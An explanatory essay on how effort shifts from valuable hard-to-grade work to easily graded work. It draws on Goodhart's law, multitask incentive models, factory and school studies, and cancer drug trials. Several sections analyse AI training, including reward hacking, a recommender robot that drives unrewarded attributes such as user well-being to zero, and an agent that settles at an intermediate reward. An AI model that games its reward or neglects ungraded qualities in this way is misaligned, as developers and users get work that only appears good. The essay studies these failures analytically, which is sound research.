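# How easily graded tasks displace valuable work that is hard to grade

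## What makes work easy or hard to grade

Displacement is the movement of effort from work that is hard to grade to work that is easy to grade. It can occur wherever someone uses scores to decide what to do next. It also occurs in machine learning, because developers train AI systems by scoring their attempts and reinforcing the ones that score well. Valuable work that can only be scored late or at great expense, or can't be scored at all, tends to get less effort than someone who knew its real value would give it.

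A machine-learning researcher with a month to spend could try to raise a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers, which a program can score overnight. The researcher could instead try to find out why a popular training method works, but other researchers may need years to judge whether the answer is right and whether it mattered. After a month, the benchmark project gives up to thirty scores and a fair idea of which changes helped, while the other gives some notes and a hunch. The post *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* says that the skill of choosing good research ideas has "incredibly long feedback loops", and that even peer review often fails to reveal how much an idea will matter. Even if every benchmark score is correct, the researcher may continue that project only because there is more evidence of progress after a month.

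### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warnings about scores concern a different problem, that a score can stop meaning what it used to mean. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the monetary measure that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked at a conference in Sydney that year that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography lists one of his papers for the conference as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it "a humorous, throwaway line" based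 on only limited observation. The wording most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *Improving ratings*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had noticed much the same thing in social statistics, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with noticing it first. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark was about a statistical relationship, but Campbell was also worried about the work being measured. In one of his cases, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers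 to items on the final test. In another, an employment office rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, which they could do without misreporting any placements.

Later writers tried to say exactly how a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing one values, comes apart from its goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

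- **Regressional:** whoever selects on an imperfect proxy also selects for the error in it, as a basketball team would if it drafted players on height alone (the example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the proxy into a range where the old relationship fails, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can properly measure.
- **Causal:** the person using the proxy intervenes and so changes the relationship, as when a builder trusts a model of wind speeds and then puts up enough windmills to slow the wind.
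- **Adversarial:** someone else, with different goals, breaks the relationship.

The first mechanism, the regressional case, can occur without anyone making a mistake or acting in bad faith. If true quality and measurement error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a candidate who scores two points above average will be, on average, one point better than average, and the other point is luck. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this case doesn't resemble what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be much use. The first objection seems fair, because the relationships Goodhart described in 1975 collapsed, whereas in the regressional case the best scorers are still better than average, only by less than their scores suggest.

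El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong version, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. If very large gaps are not too rare, pushing the measure up can harm the goal.

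### Gaming and displacement

Displacement can occur without a gap between proxy and goal. All four mechanisms require such a gap, as does gaming, which means raising the score on a task without doing the task better.

Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. Even if it never made a mistake, using it could displace valuable work that is hard to grade. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) counts proofs among the tasks where AI systems are progressing fastest, since a system can write an attempt, check it and try again. A mathematics department might sensibly respond by producing more formal proofs, all of them valid. But no checker assesses which conjectures are worth proving or whether a new definition will help anyone think, and the department may move hours from those questions to proofs without anyone cheating. A better proof checker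 would not reverse this shift and might well increase it.

Some of that shift could be right. Quick feedback makes work more productive, and a planner who knew the value of everything would still move some effort to proofs once they became easy to check. Value is lost when other questions get less effort only because they have no grader, even though they are worth as much as before.

Displacement can be classified as a form of Goodhart's law: if the goal is good mathematics as a whole, a count of proofs is a flawed measure of it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of case, in which a goal has several causes and the metric relates to only some of them. But gaming and displacement call for different repairs. Someone who discovers gaming can build a better test of the same task. Fixing displacement requires either finding some way to grade the neglected work or making rewards depend less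 on grades.

Public management research also makes this distinction. Kelman and Friedman's *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009) defines "effort substitution" as reducing effort on the unmeasured parts of a job, and gaming as making the measured part look better without improving it. They looked for both in England after the National Health Service set a maximum wait of four hours in emergency departments. Using data from all 155 hospital trusts, they found that waits fell dramatically between 2003 and 2006, with no evidence of either side effect.

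Displacement is not automatic. Measured work takes effort that could have gone to other work, but if a target brings in new money or cuts waste, the unmeasured work may lose nothing. A finding of no displacement is hard to be sure of, though, because the work most at risk usually has the poorest records.

People can also game a measure without neglecting other valuable work. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of British officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them. The scheme failed because the measure was flawed.

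*Holding Accountability to Account* (Rothstein, 2008) describes how federal and state rules judged American schools almost entirely on mathematics and reading scores. Science, social studies, art, music and physical education then got less attention, which would have happened even if the tests had measured mathematics and reading perfectly. Schools could also game the scores by holding weak pupils back in the grade before the test, or by suspending pupils likely to do badly. Rothstein argues that the point of an incentive is to redirect attention to whatever earns the reward, and that a critic denied this by thinking that good teachers "can and should" raise scores without neglecting other subjects.

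Whether a case counts as gaming or displacement depends partly on how one divides up the work. In one of Rothstein's examples, schools drilled basic math skills, which are easy to test, at the expense of harder reasoning. If teaching mathematics is a single task, the test was a flawed measure of it, and the drilling was gaming. If teaching basic skills and teaching reasoning are separate tasks, the test may have measured the first well, and the drilling displaced the second.

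Displacement of effort is easy to confuse with what the sociologist Robert Merton called "displacement of goals" in 1949, in which officials come to value a rule for its own sake and forget its purpose. People can shift their effort without changing what they value. For example, a teacher can cut the art lesson and still believe that art matters.

### Five properties of gradable work

Work is gradable to the extent that a grader can score it quickly, cheaply, repeatedly and with little dispute. The grader may be a program, a person, a model or a later outcome. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, such as a sudoku. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train AI on, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that has them. They describe human work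 about as well:

1. **Objective truth:** everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. **Speed:** a grader can check a solution in a few seconds.
3. **Scalability:** it can check many solutions at the same time.
4. **Low noise:** the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. **Continuous reward:** the grader can rank many solutions to one problem, instead of only passing or failing them.

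One puzzle Wei mentions, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five. Most benchmarks lack the fifth because each answer is simply right or wrong, but averaging over many questions gives a score that moves in small steps. Wei's example at the other end is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in a moment. Whether it benefits a general population has an objective answer, but finding out would take years, and the results would probably be noisy because so much else affects people's health.

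*The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on rewards for AI coding agents, divides the quality of a check into scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and finds that the main challenge is achieving all three at once. Robustness has no clear counterpart on Wei's list. A check may have the fourth property on that list, following quality closely across ordinary answers, but lose it once long training has led a model to answers that pass the check. The task is then gradable only until the grades are used for training, which is Goodhart's problem again.

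People can also make tasks easier to grade. As Wei points out, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and good test cases spare a programmer from reading someone else's code line by line. Once someone has built a check, everyone can use it, so which tasks are gradable depends partly on where people have chosen to build graders. This also skews the public picture of progress. Wei remarks that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, and *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on measuring AI capabilities, argues that existing evaluations contain too few tasks that are hard to evaluate.

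### Cost, delay, disagreement and bad judgement

Work can fail to be gradable for quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. (Some tasks are also unsafe to check by trying out the result.)

The simplest reason work is hard to grade is cost. In the first trial of the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American survey of what pupils know, in 1970, trained evaluators visited schools and rated how well 13- and 17-year-olds cooperated as they worked out recommendations in a group. The evaluators had a standard and could apply it, even though cooperation sounds impossible to measure. According to Rothstein, the organisers dropped such exercises because they cost too much after the budget shrank. With more money, or a cheaper way of observing, the grades would have come back.

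More money helps less when the difficulty is delay. A larger trial of the bison diet would give a more precise answer, but it could not show this year what the diet does over ten years. Likewise, doubling the budget for the researcher's question about training methods would not halve the wait for an answer.

Disagreement about goals makes work hard to grade in a different way, because there is no agreed standard to grade against. In 1935 Herbert Simon, then a student, interviewed officials in Milwaukee about the city's parks. School board members and public works administrators could not agree whether to spend spare money on supervising children's play or on physical maintenance. The board members thought mostly of recreation, while the administrators thought mostly of green space. Simon concluded that the two groups weighted the parks' goals differently.

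A made-up example shows why better measurement would not have settled the question. Suppose plan A scores 8 for recreation and 3 for green space, while plan B scores 4 and 9. If recreation has a weight of *w* and green space has the remaining 1 − *w*, plan A is worth 3 + 5*w* and plan B is worth 9 − 5*w*, so plan A wins whenever *w* is above 0.6. Even if the city established all four scores beyond doubt, an official who set *w* at 0.7 would prefer plan A and one who set it at 0.5 would prefer plan B. As Rothstein recounts, Simon and Clarence Ridley wrote in 1938 that however precise the separate measurements are, they cannot yield an overall evaluation without such weights. A council can make the parks gradable by voting for a weight, but some officials will still think that weight is wrong.

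People often use one word both for tasks with unclear goals and for tasks with clear goals whose results are hard to check. *Benchmarking real work*, for example, calls both kinds fuzzy. The two need different fixes, because funding can cover an expensive check, but a missing standard requires someone to decide what counts as good.

Flawed human judgement may be the most awkward reason work is hard to grade, because the work can look easy to grade. Graders can work quickly and cheaply, and may all agree, yet still be wrong. *LLM verification* (2025) separates properties whose truth lies in human judgement, which take few resources to verify, from properties whose truth lies in the world, which take many. For an economic policy paper, whether readers find it convincing is the first kind of property, and whether the policy would work is the second. It is easy to ask readers whether they are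 convinced and treat their answers as showing whether the policy would work.

It is also hard to measure how unreliable graders are. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, discusses how to test whether an AI assistant makes human graders better. The test needs real tasks that are too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and an independent way of knowing the right answers, which such tasks tend to lack.

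### Where selection acts

Hard-to-grade work is displaced only where someone or something makes choices based on grades. This happens at several levels, and the most familiar is how a worker spends the day. A teacher who moves an hour from art to reading practice knows what was lost, and may resent the change or quietly give the hour back to art.

After each batch of attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring outputs more likely. An attempt that nobody can score contributes nothing to this adjustment. Wei explains the importance of checking in similar terms, arguing that a network learns most when its developers can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information about what was good.

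Small differences in how often funders renew projects compound over repeated reviews. Suppose a funder starts with equal numbers of fast and slow projects and reviews them every three years. Each time, it renews 80 per cent of the fast projects, which have results to show, and 50 per cent of the slow ones, which don't yet. This looks fairly patient, but after three reviews about 51 per cent of the fast projects remain and only 12.5 per cent of the slow ones, so fast projects make up four fifths of the remainder. If the slow projects needed ten years to pay off, most of them ended before anyone could have known their value.

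A field can also move towards work that is easy to grade even if every researcher keeps doing the work they prefer, because selection can decide which people and laboratories survive. Manheim and Garrabrant note that selection pressure may act over generations, with each new set of states arising from those selected before. For example, a laboratory that relies on quick results keeps its grants and trains students who set up similar laboratories, while one whose question needs ten years of work loses its funding and closes in year six.

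## A model of effort split between measured and unmeasured tasks

Economists have a standard model of how a bonus for one task draws effort away from another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built it partly to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected the kind of neglect that Rothstein later described in American schools.

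In a simple version of the model, a teacher divides working time between basic skills, which a test measures with some random error, and reasoning, which nothing measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point on the test. How tiring the work is depends only on total hours, so an hour on basic skills is as tiring as an hour on reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point, so the teacher will put in some hours without a bonus.

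Under a fixed wage, the teacher works those hours and is willing to divide them however the school asks. With even a tiny bonus for basic skills, the teacher moves every hour to them, because an hour on reasoning pays nothing extra. If the school can't do without reasoning, the best bonus is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how careful or helpful the builder is. If the job is worthless without that care, a fixed price is the best contract, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

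Real teachers would not all switch at the first dollar. The sudden jump comes from treating the two kinds of hour as perfectly interchangeable. When the cost of work also depends on the mix of tasks, and the teacher does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the same for reasoning. C₁₂ is the amount by which more effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the amounts by which more effort on each task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The denominator reflects an older reason for weak incentives. A bonus tied to a noisy test (large σ²) makes pay uncertain, which is unwelcome to a teacher who dislikes risk (large r).

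Suppose the test has no random error, so that the denominator is 1, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. If B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8, the best bonus is 10 − 4 = 6. The school pays 6 for teaching worth 10 because extra work on basic skills reduces work on reasoning. If B₂ were 20, the best bonus would be 10 − 10 = 0, even though the test has no random error.

A low-powered incentive is a reward that depends only weakly on the measured score. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that American fast-food chains used both weak and strong incentives. Franchisees paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A possible explanation, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and so has a reason to protect it, whereas a salaried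 manager with a large sales bonus might sacrifice it to raise current sales.

### Giving the tasks to different people

An employer can also change who does which tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and many small tasks, some easier to measure than others. They find that the employer should make only one worker responsible for each task, and should give all the easily measured tasks to one worker and all the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The worker with the easily measured tasks should get strong bonuses and do more work. These bonuses don't displace unmeasured work, because that worker has none to neglect. A school, for example, could have one teacher for basic skills and another for reasoning, and tie only the first teacher's pay to results.

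The advice only works if employers can separate the tasks. A factory can't easily hire one person to make a clock quickly and another to make the same clock carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their model exaggerates how freely employers can regroup work. When tasks can't be separated, they suggest restricting competing activities, for example by banning private phone calls in an office where performance is hard to measure.

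### The same split in AI training

Training an AI system resembles writing a contract, because the developer has to state in advance what will earn a reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) traces this comparison to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), who treated the reward as an incomplete contract. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's model with an AI system as the worker.

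In their model, the system's output has several qualities, and the designer values each with a true weight w. The grader rewards only some of them, with weights r. The system divides a fixed budget of effort as if it were maximising a mixture of the grade and the designer's real goal, and λ is the share that comes from the grade. Each quality therefore has an effective weight:

- **Graded quality:** λr + (1 − λ)w
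- **Ungraded quality:** (1 − λ)w

At the system's best split of effort, the effective weight times the extra output from a little more effort is the same for every quality (the first-order condition). Otherwise the system could do better by moving effort from one quality to another. Wang and Huang don't need the system to have motives in any deeper sense. They propose estimating λ by comparing the system's behavior with and without evaluation.

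Suppose a coding system has 100 hours to divide between making a program correct, which a test suite scores accurately, and making it readable, which nothing scores. The two are equally valuable, and the total value is the square root of the hours on correctness plus the square root of the hours on readability. All the weights w and r are 1. Another hour on a task adds about 1/(2√hours) to its output, so the first-order condition makes the hours on each task proportional to the square of its effective weight. If half the motive comes from the grade, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5 and their squares are 1 and 0.25, so correctness gets 80 hours and readability gets 20.

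| Share of motive from the grade (λ) | Hours on correctness | Hours on readability | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| Half | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| Nine tenths | about 99 | about 1 | 10.95 |
| All | 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

No row involves gaming, since the tests are accurate and the program does become more correct. At λ = ½ (the 80/20 split), readability loses 60 per cent of its hours, but total value falls by only 5 per cent because the first hours spent on any task are the most productive, and readability still gets those. At λ = 9/10 (the 99/1 split), the loss in total value is 23 per cent. The losses are much larger if the program needs both qualities to be useful. For example, if value were the product of the two square roots, the ideal split would be worth 50, the 80/20 split 40 and the 99/1 split about 10.

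### Late grades and parallel trials

A late grade can have much the same effect as a missing one. Over 90 days, a system can make 129,600 successive corrections if each score arrives one minute after the attempt, but only three if each score takes 30 days. With one task of each kind, the system would receive 43,200 scores on the fast task before its first on the slow one, and until then it would have no grades to learn from on the slow task.

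Running trials in parallel lets researchers test more options in each round, but it doesn't increase the number of rounds. Suppose each trial takes 30 days and a design has ten settings with two options each. Someone with enough money could test all 1,024 combinations at once and know the best when the trials end, but only because the full list is known on the first day. If each result determines what to try next, as it often does in research, 90 days allow only three steps, however many trials run in parallel.

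Grading an early sign of progress shortens the wait, but it can lead an agent to never pursue the final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a small reward for being at an intermediate goal and a large one for reaching the final goal. After reaching the final goal, the agent must go through a very long stretch without reward, so the policy with the highest average reward stays at the intermediate goal forever.

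### When neglected work can do harm

In the coding example, total value never drops below 10 because the system can't spend fewer than zero hours on readability. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what can happen when the minimum is much lower. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a robot a reward that includes only some of them. The robot can always gain by taking resources from an omitted attribute. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

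Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but rewards only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As resources move evenly from the unrewarded pair to the rewarded pair, the total first rises to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, so a designer who checked the results early would conclude that the reward was working. The total then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

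Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing benefits and rising costs tend to satisfy the first condition. The second matters a lot in practice, because unreadable code may only be a nuisance, while neglecting safety can do harm that far outweighs the value of the rewarded work.

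Leaving something out can also be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom never ranks a worse result above a better one, but a reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning it above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. As a rough rule, designers can leave out details that together matter less than any one thing they include.

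Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that regular correction can prevent the loss. If the robot doesn't waste resources and the person keeps updating the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time, each step can be an improvement. But the robot must not change the world too much between updates. If the safe amount of change stays the same, a robot whose reward is updated every 30 days instead of every minute has to work 43,200 times more slowly.

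### A bonus for quantity in Chinese factories

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for quantity will reduce quality when the employer can't see who is responsible for it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested this with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China, who did simple work assembling and packing clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the units and kept no record of who had made them. For about a day, the researchers offered each worker a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. On another day, the same worker got only a letter of encouragement. Inspectors secretly checked every unit.

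Output was 25.6 per cent above its starting level with the bonus and 9.4 per cent above it with the letter. The average defect rate was 0.9 per cent at the start, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. These averages suggest that the bonus raised the defect rate by about a third compared with the letter. Hong and colleagues' main estimate is a rise of 72.4 per cent, but that figure needs some care because it relies on logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, and about a quarter of the hourly defect rates were zero, so they added a tiny number to every rate. They found the same pattern without logarithms.

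Either way, workers gave up some quality for quantity. Output still rose after subtracting the defects, so whether the bonus was a mistake depends on what a faulty alarm costs.

The trade-off appeared only among workers on a flat hourly wage. For them the bonus raised output by 29.0 per cent and the defect rate by 97.0 per cent. Workers who already earned piece rates increased output by 3.7 per cent, with no significant change in defects. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues also found a significant trade-off only among flat-rate workers. The researchers tentatively suggest that the piece-rate workers were already close to their limits.

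Earlier tests of the model had mixed results. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which paying teachers for results did not worsen unrewarded outcomes. They suspect that many studies missed the effect because someone was monitoring the unrewarded work. When an economics journal paid referees to be prompt, their signed recommendations to the editor did not get worse, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

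### What can weaken displacement

The coding example fixes the total at 100 hours, but a reward may also increase total effort. Making up for the bad split would take 11 per cent more hours if λ is one half, and 67 per cent more if λ is nine tenths.

The flat-rate workers in Fujian clearly had such spare capacity. The letter alone raised their output by 21.1 per cent, and it did not significantly raise defects when each worker was compared with their own starting level. The bonus also drew on this capacity, but it gave workers a reason to shift effort away from quality. Spare capacity therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that a bonus will raise output without harming quality.

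**Intrinsic motivation**, the 1 − λ in Wang and Huang's weights, is all that supports the ungraded work. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), a working paper on managers' pay, proposes using it by choosing the right manager. In the coding example, a system that cared twice as much about readability as the designer does would return to a 50/50 split at λ = ½, because both effective weights would be 1. But an employer who can't measure a kind of work may also struggle to tell which candidates really care about it.

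Complementary tasks can reverse the advice to keep bonuses low. If practice in basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula is negative. With the earlier numbers and C₁₂ at minus half of C₂₂, the best bonus rises from 6 to 14, which is more than the direct value of the basic skills. This reversal requires that work on one task make the other easier for the teacher, not just that the school value having both.

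**Transfer**, in which training on one task improves performance on another, has a similar effect. Suppose each hour spent on correctness improves readability as much as a quarter of an hour spent on readability itself. The ideal split is then about 76/24, worth 15.28. A system with λ at one half or nine tenths would spend all 100 hours on correctness, which would be worth 15, less than 2 per cent below the ideal. Even modest transfer can make an extreme split almost harmless, so the harm from such a split depends heavily on how much transfer language models show in experiments.

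Rough grading of all the work may also do better than precise grading of part of it. Andrabi and Brown (2022), in *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Teacher Productivity*, compared the two in a randomised trial in 230 Pakistani schools. Some teachers' pay depended on test scores and others' on a manager's judgement. According to their 2019 registration, *Subjective versus Objective Performance Pay for Teachers*, the manager rated a teacher's effort to improve academic performance from 0 to 100 and gave a short justification.

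Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts. But Andrabi and Brown found that test-based pay lowered the quality of teaching, and that pupils did worse on outcomes other than test scores than they did under pay based on managers' ratings. The managers' scale was imprecise and worded in terms of academic performance, yet it seems to have given teachers less reason to neglect everything else.

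### Is distortion inevitable?

Wang and Huang claim in their first proposition that the system will put too little effort into the ungraded qualities whenever the grader has fewer dimensions than the quality of the work and the grade has some influence. They present this as true of any real evaluation, since no score can capture everything.

The proof covers less than that. It assumes that the grader rewards some qualities separately and ignores the rest, but Wang and Huang's axiom about limited evaluation also allows a single score that combines all of them. If the coding system's score were the total value of the program, the system would split its hours 50/50 at any λ. Wang and Huang reply to a version of this objection that a single score lets a system improve in only one direction, which is true, but greater total value is the right direction. Nobody has a perfect overall score, and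 real ones probably favour whatever graders notice first, so some distortion is still likely. Its size depends on the errors in the score and can't be calculated from the number of dimensions.

Wang and Huang's "distortion index", the effective weight divided by the true weight, has a related problem. When all tasks are equally productive, they treat an index of 1 as the boundary between too much effort and too little, but whether a task gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other tasks. In the coding example, correctness has an index of 1, but at λ = ½ it gets 80 hours instead of 50 because readability's index is only 0.5.

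Their second proposition is about AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a database. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools, but only 10 per cent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion grows as agents get more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

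Coverage falls under these assumptions, but the loss need not keep growing. Suppose there are many equally valuable qualities, output is the square root of effort, λ is 0.9, and each graded quality has a reward weight of 1. When the grader covers half of the qualities, the loss is 23 per cent of the ideal value. The loss rises to 42 per cent when the grader covers a tenth of them, then falls to 23 per cent at a hundredth and 4 per cent at a thousandth. It shrinks at very low coverage because the few graded qualities draw little effort away from the rest, so the system divides most of its effort sensibly.

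Wang and Huang's conclusion holds in this example if the developer instead keeps the total reward the same and divides all of it among a few graded qualities. Even a system with λ at one half then loses about 80 per cent of the ideal value when coverage falls to a hundredth. Training an agent only on whether it passes a final test may be close to this case. But a final test can also catch failures in many interactions at once, in which case coverage is higher than a count of separate checks would indicate.

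Wang and Huang suggest giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring the qualities that its evaluation leaves out. This experiment could help settle the matter, but they leave it for future work.

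## Cancer drug trials: less research where results take longer

Cancer research is a good test of whether delay alone can displace valuable work. To sell a new cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it helps patients live longer. Patients want the same thing, so the measure is close to the goal. But the time a trial needs to show this varies widely between groups of patients. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) used this variation to test whether companies neglect research that takes longer to produce results.

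A trial can't show that a drug prolongs life until enough patients have died to compare those who took it with those who didn't. Suppose a trial of 1,000 patients needs 200 deaths. If 80 per cent of such patients survive for five years, the trial needs five years. If only 20 per cent do, and their risk of dying stays constant, it needs about eight months. Enrolling more patients would shorten the wait but cost more.

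Budish and colleagues describe two real prostate cancer trials, both published in 2011, that had roughly these survival rates. The trial for metastatic cancer, which has spread to distant parts of the body, followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years. The trial for localised cancer followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. A private company, Cougar Biotechnology, paid for the shorter trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one.

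### The patent clock and impatience

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file when they discover a compound, because a competitor might otherwise patent it first, so they almost always hold the main patents before they start testing on people. Each year of trials then means one less year of protected sales. An 18-year trial leaves two years at most before other manufacturers can sell copies.

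Companies may also discount future profits more heavily than society would, which would discourage them from running long trials even if patents never expired.

A made-up example separates the two effects. Two drugs would be equally useful and equally profitable in each year on the market, but one needs a 3-year trial and the other an 18-year trial. Each year of waiting makes the benefits 5 per cent less valuable to society, because people prefer benefits sooner and a better drug may come along. An impatient company takes off roughly another 5 per cent a year. Budish and colleagues' formulas then give these values for the slow drug:

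| Who is valuing the drugs | Value of the slow drug (quick drug = 100) |
|---|---|
| Society | 46 |
| Impatient company, patent never expires | 21 |
| Patient company, 20-year patent | 8 |
| Impatient company, 20-year patent | 5 |

Society also prefers the quick drug, so some preference for short trials is right. The distortion is the gap between 46 and the lower figures. Starting the patent clock when the drug goes on sale would raise the patient company's figure to 46, but the impatient company's only to 21. Research subsidies could help with both lost patent time and company impatience.

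American law already makes up for some of the lost time. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 gives some companies an extra half-year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, as long as the period of protected sales doesn't exceed 14 years. In the example, this would give the slow drug seven years of protected sales instead of two. Its value to the patient company would rise from 8 to 24, which is still only about half of its value to society.

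Budish and colleagues can't tell from their data whether patents or impatience matter more. The table doesn't show which matters more either, because its figures depend on the discount rates chosen.

### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

To measure research, Budish and colleagues used a National Cancer Institute registry that lists which patients can join each trial. They matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by the organ where the cancer began and how far it had spread. Companies ran far more trials on advanced cancers than on early ones, as did public funders:

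| Patients | Approximate five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Not recorded, but poor | 17,679 |
| Metastatic cancer | 10 per cent | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | 50 per cent | 10,404 |
| Localised cancer | 70 per cent | 6,083 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | Not applicable | 523 |

Across the 201 groups, a survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 per cent fewer trials. The pattern was similar when Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost to the disease. It also held when they compared stages of the same cancer and when they excluded metastatic cancers.

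This doesn't yet show that the wait for results is why there is less research. Better drugs for early cancers might be scientifically harder to develop, or demand for them might be weaker. Even if companies avoid long trials because of their length, society has some reason to avoid them too.

### Blood cancers and shorter trials

Researchers can test drugs for blood cancers without waiting for deaths. Doctors can count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether leukaemia has gone into remission, and the FDA has long accepted such results as evidence that a drug works. These results are **surrogate endpoints**, early measurements that stand in for a later outcome such as survival. In Budish and colleagues' sample, 92 per cent of approved drugs for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with 53 per cent for other cancers.

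Research on blood cancers did not fall as survival rose, which is what we would expect if long waits put companies off. Blood cancers with better survival had more trials. Overall, blood cancers had 112 per cent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or about 59 per cent more after adjusting for years of life lost. From this comparison, Budish and colleagues roughly estimate that cutting the wait by one year increases research by 7 to 23 per cent.

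Budish and colleagues found no significant difference in the amount of research between the deadliest blood cancers and other cancers that are similarly deadly. A surrogate saves little time for these cancers because survival results arrive quickly anyway. If blood cancers drew more research simply because they were easier to study, the deadliest ones should draw more too. Any other rival explanation also has to account for why the extra research appears only when patients live longer.

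Surgery might also explain why there is less drug research on early solid tumours than on blood cancers. Surgeons can often remove a localised tumour, which leaves less for a new drug to do, but they can't cut out leukaemia. Surgery would make little difference to research on the deadliest cancers of either kind. Adjusting for years of life lost accounts for some of this difference, but probably not all.

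### Public and private trials

The comparison with blood cancers can't show that companies avoid long trials more than they should. For that, Budish and colleagues compared trials with public and private funding. When survival was ten points higher, there were 8.6 per cent fewer public trials and about 13 per cent fewer private ones. They describe the private relationship as about 35 per cent stronger, but 13 is about 50 per cent more than 8.6. (The extra 4.4 points are about a third of the private figure.)

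Among roughly 120 trials with a known funder that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all had public funding. The longest credible private trial lasted 18.7 years. The registry does not record the funder for about half of all trials, but this would bias the comparison only if the missing funder data were related to patients' survival.

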